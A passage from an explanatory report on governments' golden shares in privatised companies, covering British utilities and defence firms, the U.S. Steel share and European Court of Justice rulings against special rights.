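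| 14 February 1995 | The government clears the bid without a monopolies inquiry | Northern 11.6%; the others 4% on average |
| 6 March 1995 | The French company Lyonnaise des Eaux reveals a bid for Northumbrian Water | Northumbrian 18%; other water companies about 3% on average |
| 7 March 1995 | The electricity regulator says he may tighten price controls | Electricity companies −16% on average |
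| 31 March 1995 | The electricity special shares expire | No abnormal movement |

Share prices reacted to evidence that somebody would take advantage of the special shares' expiry, but not to the expiry itself, because investors had known the date for years. When Trafalgar House showed its interest, even companies without a bidder rose, presumably because investors thought those companies might be next. Newspapers reported talk of a raider buying 14.9% of Northern Electric and holding it until the special share expired. The day after Trafalgar's announcement, the government said it would keep the special shares until 31 March, and Northern's share price dipped.

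The premium for the limit's removal is harder to estimate. Northern's cumulative abnormal return over the forty trading days around the announcement was between 20% and 25%, but the company had raised its interim dividend by 30% two days before the announcement. Oxera attributes about 10 percentage points of that return, possibly more, to the prospect of a takeover.

All twelve electricity limits ended together, so no similar company kept its limit and could serve as a comparison. Oxera adjusted share prices for the wider market but did not compare the number of takeovers with that in other industries, so some of these deals may have been part of a broader merger wave. Regulation was changing too. Investors learned from the February decision that the competition authorities would tolerate at least some bids. The regulator's statement in March moved share prices more than any takeover news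 did, and Trafalgar's bid lapsed three days later.

Water companies had the same limit, which ended three months earlier for nine of them, but buyers completed only two takeovers in the first two years. Analysts at the time noted that these companies had to spend heavily on new equipment, generated less cash and faced a stricter regulator. Removing the limit made takeovers possible, but they also depended on whether bidders wanted the companies. A group of smaller companies that supplied water but did not treat sewage also fits this explanation. The government had kept no special shares in them, and buyers moved in immediately after privatisation.

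All this is strong evidence that the 15% limit held back bidders who were ready to buy. It is much weaker evidence on whether the limit harmed the companies. Oxera could not measure the takeovers' effect on long-term performance, and it found mixed results when it compared six other European companies that had special rights with similar companies without them.

The government had promised that the utilities' special shares would protect them for a limited time. It refused to end that protection even fifteen weeks early and let it expire on schedule, so the shares did not give way as Britoil's and Jaguar's did. Investors could wait for the protection to end, so they had no need to put pressure on ministers.

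### National Power

The government handled National Power very differently. The special shares in National Power and its smaller rival PowerGen, both electricity generators, had no end date. In April 1996 Southern Company, which had bought South Western Electricity the year before, said it was considering a deal with National Power. Press reports valued the deal at more than £8 billion.

On 2 May Ian Lang, the Trade and Industry Secretary, announced that he would keep both special shares, and with them the 15% limits, according to The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators*. National Power's shares fell by 32p to 527p, a loss of almost 6%, and PowerGen's fell by about 2%. Many people had expected another negotiation. Weeks earlier, The Independent had reported that ministers would let Southern proceed in return for a shake-up of the industry. The newspaper also reported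 that Southern had held provisional talks about selling power stations to win approval, but that Lang refused to meet its executives.

The veto worked before anyone made a formal offer. Southern Company said in its *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996) that the government's position had blocked its intended deal, which it argued would have increased competition and lowered prices. Lang's stated reason was that the electricity market was not yet fully competitive. The industry's regulator also opposed Southern owning both a generator and a regional supplier.

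The bid was several times larger than Ford's for Jaguar, so money alone cannot explain why this right held when the others gave way. Lang had some advantages over Ridley, as his veto had no end date for a bidder to wait for and the company was not short of capital. He also had a political reason to be firm. A week earlier he had blocked bids by National Power and PowerGen for two regional electricity companies, and The Independent reported claims that he wanted to discourage Southern to avoid another row.

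The special shares lasted about four years after Southern's bid. The government redeemed both between February 2000 and January 2001 at the companies' request, not because a hostile bidder forced it to (Hansard, 2001). The energy minister, Helen Liddell, said the government had considered whether the shares were still necessary now that the market was competitive and regulation was stronger (Hansard, 2001). After deciding to redeem them, it also sought extra benefits for consumers from the companies.

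### Why regulators made it easier to let go

A special share lets a minister choose who may own a company, but a regulator can control much of what the company does, whoever owns it. The electricity regulator held no shares in the industry, yet his threat of tighter price controls in March 1995 cut its market value by about a sixth. Ministers could also use competition law to block takeovers, as Lang did in April 1996 when he stopped two bids for regional electricity companies whose special shares had expired a year earlier.

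Officials had planned for this kind of replacement. In one privatisation paper, HM Treasury assumed that the government would eventually redeem the special shares and asked what minimum protections merger policy would then have to provide. Benjamin Werner later called such alternatives "protective equivalents", and ECGI uses the idea to explain why Britain gave up its golden shares in the utilities more easily than some other countries gave up theirs.

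Ministers gave the same explanation in 2004, when they decided to redeem their special shares in five energy companies, including National Grid Transco and Scottish Power. Patricia Hewitt, the Trade and Industry Secretary, said in Hansard (2004) that laws and regulators now adequately protected the aims behind the shares. She was also responding to European court rulings, including one against Britain's special share in the airport operator BAA. Ridley had given up the government's special powers over Jaguar even though it had no sector regulator, keeping only the government's ordinary powers over competition.

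Hewitt made an exception for British Energy, which ran nuclear power stations. The government would keep its power to approve holdings above 15% and the sale of a nuclear station, but could refuse consent only on national security grounds. It would give up its general powers over the company's business. Hewitt said these general powers had never protected the government's financial interest in the company, which arose because taxpayers would have to pay for nuclear clean-up if British Energy could not. The government would rely on contracts to protect that interest instead.

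## Have golden shares lasted longer where national security is at stake?

When Patricia Hewitt gave up most of the government's powers over British Energy in 2004, she kept a veto on national security grounds. Ministers had kept older special shares for similar reasons in the defence company BAE Systems and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which supplies nuclear propulsion for submarines. Both shares have lasted about four decades, far longer than those in the water and electricity companies. But ministers loosened the terms in 1989, 1998 and 2002, each time with the companies' encouragement, and the shares now protect much less than they did at the start.

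### The quota for foreign shareholders

In January 1985 the government was preparing to sell its shares in British Aerospace, which later became BAE Systems. Norman Tebbit, the Trade and Industry Secretary, told Parliament that foreigners could together hold no more than 15% of the voting shares and that the directors had to be British. According to Hansard (1985), the government would keep a special share so that nobody could change these rules without its consent.

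All foreign investors shared this limit, whereas the 15% limit at the electricity companies applied to each investor separately. If foreigners' combined holdings exceeded it, the latest buyer had to sell. The Independent reported in 1998 that this had happened twice at Rolls-Royce, which had the same limit.

| | All foreign holders together | Any one foreign holder | Reason ministers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
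| At privatisation | 15% | No separate limit | Keep the companies under British control |
| August 1989 | 29.5% | No separate limit | European Commission's concerns and the companies' international business |
| March 1998 | 49.5% | 15% | Competitiveness in world markets |
| March 2002 | No limit | 15% | The remaining rules were enough to prevent foreign control |

A limit on foreign ownership restricts a company more as foreign demand for its shares grows. Suppose a British company has 1,000 shares, foreigners own 488 of them and the limit is 49.5%. If the company issues 100 new shares, foreigners may own 544, so they can buy only 56 of the new ones. The company has to sell the other 44 to British investors, even if Americans would pay more.

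The first increase in the limit followed pressure from the companies and from the European Commission, which was worried about citizens of other member states who wanted to buy Rolls-Royce shares. Ministers nearly doubled the limit and agreed to review it at the end of 1992, according to Hansard (1989). In May 1990 they let Rolls-Royce change its articles to make it easier to set up a programme of depositary receipts, certificates that give foreign investors an interest in a company's shares. The limit stayed at 29.5%, according to Hansard (1990).

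A minister told the House of Lords that by February 1997 Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace both wanted to abolish the limit on foreign ownership, which they believed made it harder for them to compete internationally (Hansard, 1997). The Independent's *Rolls-Royce and BAe boosted as Battle lifts foreign ceiling* reports that they lobbied hard and argued that the limit depressed their share prices. Foreigners already owned 29.39% of British Aerospace, which left almost no room for new foreign buyers. The government raised the limit to 49.5% in March 1998, and both companies' shares rose on the news.

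The same deal made one rule stricter by limiting any one foreign shareholder to 15%. Since 1989, a single foreign investor could in principle have bought nearly 30% of either company. Hansard (1998) shows that the companies themselves proposed the new limit.

Foreign investors filled the larger quota within four years. On 25 March 2002 they owned 48.79% of BAE (BAE Systems, 2002). The next day Hewitt agreed to remove the quota, subject to a shareholder vote on 3 May. Foreign ownership passed the limit before the vote, reaching 49.86% on 29 April (BAE Systems, *Level of Foreign-held Shares*, 2002). The company had already arranged that nobody would have to sell before the meeting, although holders could not vote shares that were under a notice to sell. Shareholders approved the change, and the notices lapsed.

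The companies' main argument was financial. They complained that the quota would stop foreigners from buying more shares and so damage the share price (IndustryWeek 2002). Gill, in the aviation magazine *Flight International*, expected the change to give the companies better access to American capital. Foreign investors kept buying shares, and the companies' own managers asked ministers to let foreigners buy more, so nobody had to threaten the government.

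Ministers also relaxed the rules on directors. By 2002, all of BAE's executive directors and three-quarters of the Rolls-Royce board had to be British. Hewitt replaced both rules with a requirement for a simple British majority, which had to include the chief executive and any executive chairman (Hansard, 2002). The government also gave up its right to appoint a director at BAE, which had been a rare chance to influence the company from inside.

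The government gave up the quota but kept the limit on any single foreign holder. The quota hurt ordinary foreign investors, who might want 1% or 2% of the company but not control. The single-holder limit cost them little except the chance of a takeover premium. Managers also had a reason to like that limit, because keeping out foreign bidders helps protect their jobs.

### The treaty exception for arms

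Early on, Britain defended these limits by relying on an exception in European law. In February 1989 a minister told Parliament that Article 223 of the European treaty justified the limit at Rolls-Royce. The article let a member state take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect the essential interests of its security (Hansard, 1989). The exception is now Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

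The words "it considers necessary" in Article 346 give a government more freedom than the ordinary proportionality test, which requires a restriction to serve a legitimate public aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it. Under that test, a government defending a golden share in an airport or an oil company has to persuade the court that it needs the share, whereas a government relying on Article 346 can start from its own judgement about its security.

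The exception covers only measures connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material, not national security in general. These measures must not harm competition in products that are not specifically for military use. Rolls-Royce, for example, makes engines for airliners as well as for warplanes and submarines, so a limit on who can own the whole company also restricts investment in its civilian business.

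Six months after ministers cited Article 223 to defend the 15% quota, they agreed to raise the limit to 29.5%. Their discussions with the Commission were confidential, so it is hard to tell whether they doubted their legal case or mainly wanted to help the companies. The Article 223 exception may have helped them keep a lower limit than the Commission would otherwise have accepted. It no longer matters for British golden shares, because Britain has left the European Union, but member states can still use it to defend theirs.

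### What the British shares still protect

BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) still make it a "cardinal principle" that the company should remain under British control. If the directors believe a foreign person has an interest in more than 15% of the votes, they must give notice that the excess has to be sold, normally within 21 days. The shares covered by the notice lose their votes immediately. If the owner does not comply, the company sells the shares and gives the owner the proceeds.

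More than half of BAE's directors must be British, and if they lose their majority, the newest foreign directors normally have to leave first. No minister has to act unless somebody wants to change this rule. The voting form for the 2026 annual meeting includes no resolution to change the articles (BAE Systems, 2026).

BAE's special share gives the government no vote and no economic stake beyond the £1 it paid. Under the share, BAE needs the government's consent to change the protected articles, but not to sell its factories or shipyards. A foreign company could not buy more than 15% of BAE, but the special share would not stop it from buying one of BAE's businesses.

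Under Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022), the company needs the government's consent to sell a material part of its submarine nuclear business or of the whole group. A part is material if it accounts for at least a quarter of the relevant net assets or average profits, or if its sale price is at least a quarter of those net assets. The government can also veto a voluntary winding-up.

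The Rolls-Royce articles also cover new outside capital. Rolls-Royce could lose control of its nuclear subsidiary without selling any shares, if the subsidiary sold enough new shares to somebody else. The articles treat this as a disposal, so the veto applies to it too. The 25% test uses the accounts of the whole subsidiary, even if Rolls-Royce keeps a large minority stake.

Both companies' articles also make it easy to loosen the rules further. The board can suspend or change the protected rules by regulation, without a shareholder vote, if the government approves. These regulations can raise the 15% limit for a foreign holder but cannot lower it. A future minister could therefore weaken the protection with much less publicity than Hewitt attracted in 2002.

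BAE's special share now prevents any one foreigner from controlling the company, but foreigners together can own most of it. This is far from the original aim, as the articles' definition of foreign control shows. Under that definition, another British company is foreign-controlled if foreigners or foreign corporations hold more than 30% of its votes. BAE itself had almost 50% foreign ownership in 2002, so it would probably have counted as foreign-controlled.

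It is hard to know how much the government would lose by giving up the two shares. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* reported that, when the European court ruled against the special share in the airport operator, competition lawyers said ministers could still block an undesirable foreign bid for BAE or Rolls-Royce on defence grounds. The government is also a major customer of both companies and decides whether they can export weapons. A buyer who took over BAE against the government's wishes could find the business worth much less than it had paid.

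These other powers probably explain why so few people have challenged the limits on control. The special shares still matter because they set a clear limit in advance that the directors have to enforce, whereas a merger veto requires a minister to act in time and give a reason for stopping a particular buyer.

### U.S. Steel

The American government has much wider powers through its golden share in U.S. Steel. Japan's Nippon Steel offered nearly $15 billion for the company in late 2023. The Biden administration blocked the deal over national security concerns. The Trump administration let it close in June 2025, after Nippon promised to invest billions and give the government a special share. Hult (2025) describes golden shares as almost unheard of in the United States.

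The golden share is one share of Class G preferred stock. The law firm Cravath, citing press reports, says the government cannot sell or transfer it and gets no economic benefit from it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, reincorporate abroad, close factories, or transfer jobs or production out of the country (Fortune, 2025). He said it would also need approval to reduce or delay $14 billion of planned investment.

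Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) puts the protected investment at $10.8 billion and reports that U.S. Steel also needs consent to cut employees' base salaries through 2030 or to buy an American competitor or a competitor of its suppliers. A separate protection for its Granite City steelworks in Illinois runs through 2027.

Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, but officials refused, according to The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel*. The share therefore has no expiry date, so a buyer cannot wait for it to lapse, as Ford could have done at Jaguar. But some of the vetoes do expire, so the share will cover less over time. In 2031 the government will still hold it but will no longer be able to use the current terms to stop a cut in base pay.

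U.S. Steel's charter also guards against some of the methods Delaware companies have used to get around vetoes. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes a clause that forbids the listed actions "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise" without the required consent, so a merger would not be an easy way to remove the golden share. Nippon owns all of the company, so it would get the full benefit of escaping the veto, but it has no obvious way to do so without the government's agreement.

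Unusually, Donald Trump or someone he chooses exercises the golden share's powers while he is president. Under any other president, the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, as the Pittsburgh news outlet Public Source reports. Newsio quotes David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers union, as objecting that Trump had gained "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation."

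The share also gives its holder the right to appoint a board member. A lawyer told S&P Global that the share seemed to be "the hook to get the director". In November 2025 Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the seat. He also authorised William Kimmitt, a senior official in the same department, to exercise powers under the share (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Like the Belgian government's seats at the gas companies, this board seat gives the holder information but not control.

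The clearest reported threat to use the veto concerned U.S. Steel's plan, in September 2025, to stop processing steel at Granite City. The company reportedly reversed the decision after Lutnick warned that the government would use its golden share. This is good evidence that the share had practical force, because the company dropped a plan it had already announced without the government having to use the veto formally.

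The share's effect on investment is less clear. In June 2026 U.S. Steel said it would spend up to $2.5 billion on its Mon Valley Works near Pittsburgh, as part of a commitment to invest $11 billion in the United States by 2028. The plan includes a new rolling mill to replace one that is 87 years old (Dufalla, 2026, *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades to Mon Valley*). The company expects the new mill to make automotive steel that the works cannot produce competitively now. U.S. Steel may have wanted the mill anyway, but the golden share would make the project harder to cancel if the steel market weakened.

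The union had opposed both the takeover and the golden share, but contract talks in 2026 gave it a chance to benefit from the share. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law report, quotes the law professor Alvin Velazquez as saying that the share gave the union leverage over matters that are normally hard to bargain about. The union started with some protection against jobs moving abroad, which it would otherwise have had to negotiate. It could also press a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, for similar promises.

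But the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants within the United States, which was one of the union's main fears. Velazquez also called the share a "wild card" when held by a president who is not consistently pro-union. Other labour experts thought the company might be more cautious about raising pay because it had less freedom to change its investments later. By late November the union's leaders backed a proposed contract, but the World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026) urged workers to vote it down. The leaders' support does not show whether the golden share improved the terms.

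The government obtained all these powers because it could block the takeover. That threat lost most of its force once the deal closed, but the share gave the government a lasting way to enforce Nippon's promises. The government also has other leverage over the company, because Nippon signed a national security agreement and the government sets the tariffs that protect American steelmakers from imports. Even at Granite City, the veto may not have been Nippon's only concern.

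The arrangement is also new, and the administration that negotiated the share still holds it and has political reasons to enforce it. A later administration might care less about a steelworks in Illinois, or might accept weaker terms in return for new investment, as British ministers did when BP bought Britoil.

### Embraer, China and Austal

Brazil's government kept a golden share in Embraer, which builds both airliners and military aircraft. The government could have vetoed Boeing's plan to take control of the airliner business, but chose not to. The plan left Embraer in charge of its main military programmes, so the government could protect much of its security interest without blocking the deal. Boeing later withdrew for its own reasons, and Embraer stayed independent. The golden share contributed little directly to that outcome, because the government had already waived its veto.

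The effect of golden shares is especially hard to isolate in China because the state's other powers are so extensive. State bodies have taken "special management shares" in subsidiaries of large technology companies. These give the state a small economic stake, often about 1%, and the right to appoint a director. ECGI reports that the government acquired golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, and warns that these may be only the visible part of a wider network.

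Chinese regulators had already used competition and financial regulation to force major changes at Alibaba before 2023, and they could do so again even if the government gave up its share. A board seat probably adds more routine influence, because a director can learn about a decision early and object quietly, before regulators need to punish the company. The board may also avoid proposals it expects the director to oppose, and outsiders would not see that influence.

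Austal, an Australian shipbuilder and the country's largest defence exporter, designed a golden share for the Australian government in 2025. According to ECGI, the government gained information and veto rights over Austal's defence shipbuilding subsidiary, and an option to buy the subsidiary if control of Austal changed. The government later let the South Korean group Hanwha increase its minority stake in Austal. It made that decision under its foreign investment law, so it did not need to use the new rights.

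The purchase option would matter more in a full takeover. At Britoil, ministers could only outvote a majority owner, whereas the Australian government could buy Austal's military business from the new owner. A bidder who mainly wanted the warship contracts would risk losing them and might not bid. But exercising the option would cost the government money, while a veto has no direct cost. The option would therefore deter bidders only if they believed that the government was willing to pay for the subsidiary and could keep it running.

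## What did the European Court of Justice rule on golden shares?

An EU member state that keeps special powers over a company outside the arms industry usually has to justify them under the ordinary rules of the single market. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has seldom accepted these justifications. In its main judgments, from 2002, 2003 and 2006, it ruled against Portugal, France, Spain, Britain and the Netherlands, and in favour of Belgium.

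The European Commission, not investors, brought these cases. The Commission, which enforces the treaties, published its view of such powers in 1997, wrote to governments it thought were breaking the rules, and sued those whose replies did not satisfy it.

### Why equal treatment was not enough

The treaty rule on free movement of capital prohibits restrictions on investment between member states, and between member states and other countries. It protects both investors who buy enough shares to help run a company and those who buy a few shares only for the return.

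Portugal clearly broke the rule by limiting how many shares investors from other member states could buy in certain privatised companies. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Portugal* (2002), the government admitted the breach in principle but said its policy since 1994 had been not to use the power. The court ruled that this policy did not make the law compliant, because officials could change it at will, which left investors uncertain of their rights.

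Portugal also required the finance minister's consent before anyone, Portuguese or foreign, acquired more than 10% of the votes in some of these companies. They were in banking, insurance, energy and transport, according to a press summary from the European Court of Justice. The government argued that the rule treated all nationalities alike. The court held that the treaty forbids more than unequal treatment. A rule that applies to everyone can still make shares harder to buy and discourage people in other countries from investing.

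The European Court of Justice gave its fullest explanation of how a government veto discourages investors in *Commission v Netherlands* (2006). A government with a veto might block a decision that the company's managers think is good for business. That possibility lowers the share price and makes the shares less attractive. Suppose investors expect a merger to raise a share's value from €100 to €120. If they see a one-in-ten chance that a minister will block the merger, they will pay only €118.

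However, anyone who buys at €118 has already received a discount for the risk, so a purely financial investor may not stay away. The argument is stronger for investors who want control, since a ceiling on shareholdings can stop them altogether. *Turn of the Tide* (Adolff, 2002) acknowledges that small investors rarely reach these ceilings, but argues that the ceilings still hurt them by removing the chance to sell to a bidder at a premium. The British electricity companies' share prices jumped when a bidder appeared, which supports this argument.

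The court did not ask for evidence of this kind. The Dutch government said that its special shares had not discouraged any investment, but the judges decided it was enough that the shares were likely to discourage it.

### Elf-Aquitaine and the Belgian pipelines

A restriction on capital can still be lawful if it passes the proportionality test, which Adolff divides into four conditions. The restriction must apply to all nationalities alike, serve a compelling public interest, be capable of achieving its aim and go no further than necessary.

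The European Court of Justice ruled that economic aims do not count as a compelling public interest. Portugal said it wanted to choose strategic partners for its companies, strengthen competition, modernise production and protect the state's finances, and the court rejected all of these justifications. On that reasoning, Lawson's bargain with BP over jobs and exploration spending would have been hard to defend.

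The court applied the test to France and Belgium on 4 June 2002, the same day as Portugal. In *Commission v France* (2002) and *Commission v Belgium* (2002), both governments said they needed their powers to secure energy supplies in a crisis, and the judges accepted that aim. France lost and Belgium won because they had designed their powers differently.

| Feature | France: the oil company Elf-Aquitaine | Belgium: the pipeline company SNTC and the gas company Distrigaz |
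|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | Investors needed the minister's approval before passing a tenth, a fifth or a third of the capital or votes | No approval needed |
| Disposing of assets | The minister could object to the sale or pledging of majority holdings in four subsidiaries | The minister could object to the sale, pledging or change of use of pipelines and other strategic assets |
| Stated criteria | Protection of the "national interest" | Harm to the national interest in energy, or conflict with energy policy guidelines |
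| Time limits | The court mentioned none | 21 days to object to a disposal; four working days for a government representative to challenge a board decision, and eight more for the minister to annul it |
| Reasons and judicial review | No precise criteria for judging a refusal | Formal reasons, with effective review by the courts |

Prior approval restricts a company and its investors more than a right to object later. A large investor in Elf needed the minister's agreement first, whereas the Belgian companies could go ahead unless the minister intervened in time.

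France's power over Elf's four subsidiaries was also a right to object after the company had made its decision, but the court struck it down because nothing limited the minister's discretion. The decree also gave an investor who wanted 11% of Elf no indication of what would lead the minister to refuse.

The Belgian criteria were not very precise either, since a minister could interpret "the national interest in the energy sector" broadly. The judges relied on a combination of limits. The minister could intervene only in decisions about strategic assets, had to act within days or weeks, and had to give reasons that a court could check. Belgium also had no say over who bought shares in the companies.

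Belgium also benefited from how the Commission argued its case. The Commission did not contradict the government's claim that the minister had to give formal reasons, which judges could review. The Commission suggested that licences or long-term supply contracts could protect gas supplies with less interference, but the court doubted that these would allow a quick response in an emergency.

In the French case, the Commission argued that European rules on oil stocks and an international agreement on sharing oil already protected supplies. Werner would call these measures protective equivalents. France replied that in a serious crisis it would have to requisition Elf's foreign oil reserves, which it could do only if the company's headquarters stayed in France. The court did not settle this dispute, because the minister's unlimited discretion was enough to decide the case.

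In February 1999, France sent the Commission a draft decree that would have narrowed the approval requirement to purchases that might disrupt petroleum supplies. The Commission thought this inadequate and sued that December. The narrower rule would have addressed some of the court's objections, but large investors would still have needed permission in advance.

### Spain's temporary powers

Eleven months later, on 13 May 2003, the court ruled against Spain and Britain. A Spanish law of 1995 required government approval for mergers, winding-up and certain sales of assets or shares at privatised companies. According to the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2003), these powers applied once the state's holding had fallen by at least 10% and was below half, or had fallen below 15%. Spain therefore gained special control rights as its economic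 stake shrank. Adolff describes golden shares in general as a "separation of control and residual risk".

A European Court of Justice press release (2003) explains why each part of the Spanish law failed. The judges found that Tabacalera, a tobacco company, and Argentaria, a commercial bank, did not exist to provide public services, so the government had no good reason to control them. They accepted that Spain could protect supplies of oil, electricity and telephone services in a crisis, a reason that applied to Repsol, Endesa and Telefónica. But the law gave the government such wide discretion that investors could not know when it would refuse approval.

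Companies could apparently challenge a refusal in the Spanish courts, but this offered little protection because those courts had no precise criteria for reviewing it. Spain's powers were due to last only ten years, but a time limit does not excuse a breach of the treaty.

The judges were stricter than the advocate general, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules. The European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Járabo Colomer* (2001), a press release on the first three cases, reports his view that golden shares do not in themselves break European law. Another European Court of Justice press release (2003), on the next two cases, reports that he recommended dismissing the case against Spain. Adolff thought that few observers had expected the court to depart so far from the advocate general's advice in 2002.

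### Britain's company-law defence

The British case concerned BAA, which owned seven international airports when the government privatised it in 1987. The special share had the standard British terms, including the 15% limit, and gave the government no claim on profits (European Court of Justice, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland*, 2003, German text).

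BAA needed the government's written consent to wind itself up, dispose of a designated airport or give up majority control of a subsidiary that owned one.

Britain argued that none of this restricted the movement of capital. It said that company law allows many classes of share with different rights, and that investors often buy shares without votes. BAA had issued shares on particular terms, and anyone who disliked the terms could invest elsewhere. The government also argued that a company has no duty to sell its airports, so a rule about selling them could not harm a buyer before BAA put one on the market.

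Britain relied on *Keck*, a 1993 ruling on trade in goods. In that case, the court held that some national rules about how shops sell products fall outside the treaty if they affect domestic and imported products equally. Britain argued that rules that treat all investors equally should also fall outside the treaty.

The British government also warned that if the Commission could attack BAA's special share, ordinary shareholders could use the treaty to attack any class of shares with stronger voting rights and renegotiate the terms on which they had invested. The warning would have alarmed founders with dual-class stock and trustees with vetoes, because their control also depends on unequal share classes.

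The court rejected the comparison with *Keck*. BAA's rules applied equally to everyone, but they directly affected the position of anyone buying a stake and could therefore keep investors out of the market. The court also rejected the argument that BAA's articles were a normal use of company law. The Airports Act 1986 gave the Transport Secretary the power to approve the articles, and the government had used it. In the court's view, Britain had acted as a public authority, even though it had put its powers into a company document.

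Britain expressly declined to argue that its share served a public interest, the kind of argument with which Belgium had won. It relied only on company law. That argument would have protected Britain's other special shares without a separate defence of each if it had succeeded. The court therefore never considered whether airport safety or continuity of service might justify a narrower veto, and its judgment doesn't establish that every golden share in an airport company is unlawful.

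*Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, a notice about the Commission's follow-up action, reports that on 16 September 2003 Britain announced that it would redeem the share, probably by mid-October. The government had said nothing about removing the 15% limit, which was a separate clause in BAA's articles and so would not automatically disappear with the share. But once the government had no share, changing the clause would no longer require its consent.

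The ruling put other British golden shares in doubt. In July 2003 the government held special shares in 25 companies and was checking each against the judgments (Hansard, 2003). Davies quotes the *Financial Times* as summing up the court's message to governments as "Let go". But Davies saw little chance that the Commission would pursue defence-related companies such as BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce.

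### The Dutch telephone and postal companies

The Netherlands tried a similar defence three years later. It had begun selling shares in its postal and telephone company in 1994 and had given itself a special share in the process. When the company split into the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG in 1998, the state received a special share in each. By April 2003 its ordinary shareholding had fallen to about 20% of KPN and 35% of TPG.

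These special shares covered many more decisions than Britain's share in BAA. KPN and TPG needed the state's approval to merge, break themselves up, pay dividends in shares or change important parts of their articles. They also needed it to issue new shares, so the government could decide whether outside capital came in. The state could also veto investments that would leave a company too dependent on borrowing, which meant equity below 30% of total resources for KPN and below 15% for TPG.

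The government promised to use its KPN share only to protect its interests as a major shareholder, and its TPG share only for that purpose or to protect the postal service. It also promised not to use either share to shield the companies from hostile bids. These promises did not persuade the court, because the articles of association contained no such limits.

The Netherlands argued that the special shares were not state measures because they were part of the companies' articles. The European Court of Justice disagreed, because the state had put them there during privatisation to reserve special rights for itself. The judges looked at who had decided to create the shares and why, without mentioning any statute like Britain's Airports Act. This approach makes it harder for a government to escape the rule by using private-law documents.

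They also objected that the shares gave the state influence "not justified by the size of its investment". This is close to an objection to the gap between control and economic stake itself, but its effect is limited because the court still asked whether a public interest could justify the extra influence. In the Belgian case, it had allowed a government to keep a veto through a single share.

The Netherlands offered no public-interest reason for its share in KPN. It defended its share in TPG as a way to keep the company solvent, because no other Dutch company at the time could provide a postal service to everyone at the standard required by law. The court accepted that aim but rejected the share as a means of achieving it, because the vetoes covered all of TPG's business, including activities unrelated to the postal service, and the state did not have to follow precise criteria or give reasons.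 Judges would therefore have had no effective way to review a refusal.

### Sixteen defeats and two survivors

Szabados's *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* cites sixteen judgments from 2000 to 2013 on special rights and related rules. The Dutch judgment and a 2005 ruling against Italy bring the total to eighteen. Of the eighteen, sixteen went against the public authorities.

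The court let Belgium keep its golden shares. In 2013 it also left in place a rule at Volkswagen that lets holders of a fifth of the votes block major decisions. The German state of Lower Saxony benefits from that rule because it owns about a fifth of the company, which is a large economic stake. The Belgian powers are the only ones on the list that survived without such a stake.

The Commission chose which governments to sue and had little reason to spend years on cases it expected to lose, so these figures don't show that eight out of nine golden shares in Europe were unlawful. The count also includes a few cases about general rules for energy companies rather than special rights in a particular company. The reasons governments lost are more informative than the count. They had usually kept wide discretion, and a government that accepted narrow powers, deadlines and court review had a much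 better chance of winning.

### Capital or establishment?

Scholars have criticised the court for being unclear about which part of the treaty applies. Buying control of a foreign company can fall under the treaty's protection of free movement of capital or of freedom of establishment, the right of people and companies from one member state to set up or run a business in another.

A 2009 case against Italy concerned ministers' powers to oppose anyone who acquired at least 5% of the votes in certain companies, and to veto mergers, closures and moves abroad. The court held that freedom of establishment covers a holding that gives its owner "definite influence" over a company's decisions. Free movement of capital covers direct investment, which lets a shareholder "participate effectively" in management or control.

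Szabados argues that these descriptions are too similar to separate the two freedoms. The court did not define either phrase. Some writers suggest that each country's company law should decide what counts as definite influence, but Szabados objects that governments could then choose which freedom applied to them by setting the threshold.

The influence a shareholding gives depends on how the other shares are divided as well as on its size. A shareholder with 5% may have little influence if somebody else owns 60%, but a great deal if thousands of small investors own the rest. The court therefore applied both freedoms to Italy's power to oppose share purchases. It assessed the vetoes over company decisions under freedom of establishment alone.

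In most of the earlier cases the uncertainty did not affect the result, because the court found a breach of free movement of capital and saw no need to rule separately on establishment. The choice could matter more to a non-EU bidder. Free movement of capital also covers investment from countries outside the EU, whereas freedom of establishment protects nationals of member states. An American company challenging a veto over mergers might therefore have a weaker claim if the court treated the veto purely as a matter of establishment.

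### Why the rulings do not reach private trusts

Britain's warning about ordinary share classes has not come true, because the court's reasoning depends on the state's involvement. At BAA, a minister had approved the articles under an Act of Parliament. At KPN and TPG, the state had written special rights for itself into the articles as it sold the companies.

A founder who gives a trust a veto under general company law does neither of these. The state supplies the legal framework, as it does for every company, but doesn't decide whether this company has a special share or who holds it. A private trust's share is therefore not unlawful on this ground, even if it deters investors as much as a minister's would. The trust doesn't have to show that its veto serves a public interest, publish criteria for using it or give reasons when it refuses.

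The position could change if a government became involved. A private foundation's powers would look much more like a state measure if a law gave the foundation a permanent veto over a named company, or if a minister approved those powers as a condition of privatisation.

European lawmakers could also have restricted private control rights directly. Adolff describes how, during a long attempt to agree common takeover rules, experts appointed by the Commission listed national laws that separate control from financial risk. The list included multiple votes per share, shares without votes and special rights to appoint directors. The European Parliament rejected the proposed takeover law on a tied vote in July 2001, partly because of disagreement over golden shares. Investors who dislike a private trust's veto cannot use the golden share rulings to remove it, so they must look for a weakness in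 the company's articles, sue under ordinary company law or persuade the trustees to give it up.

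## What did European governments do after the rulings?

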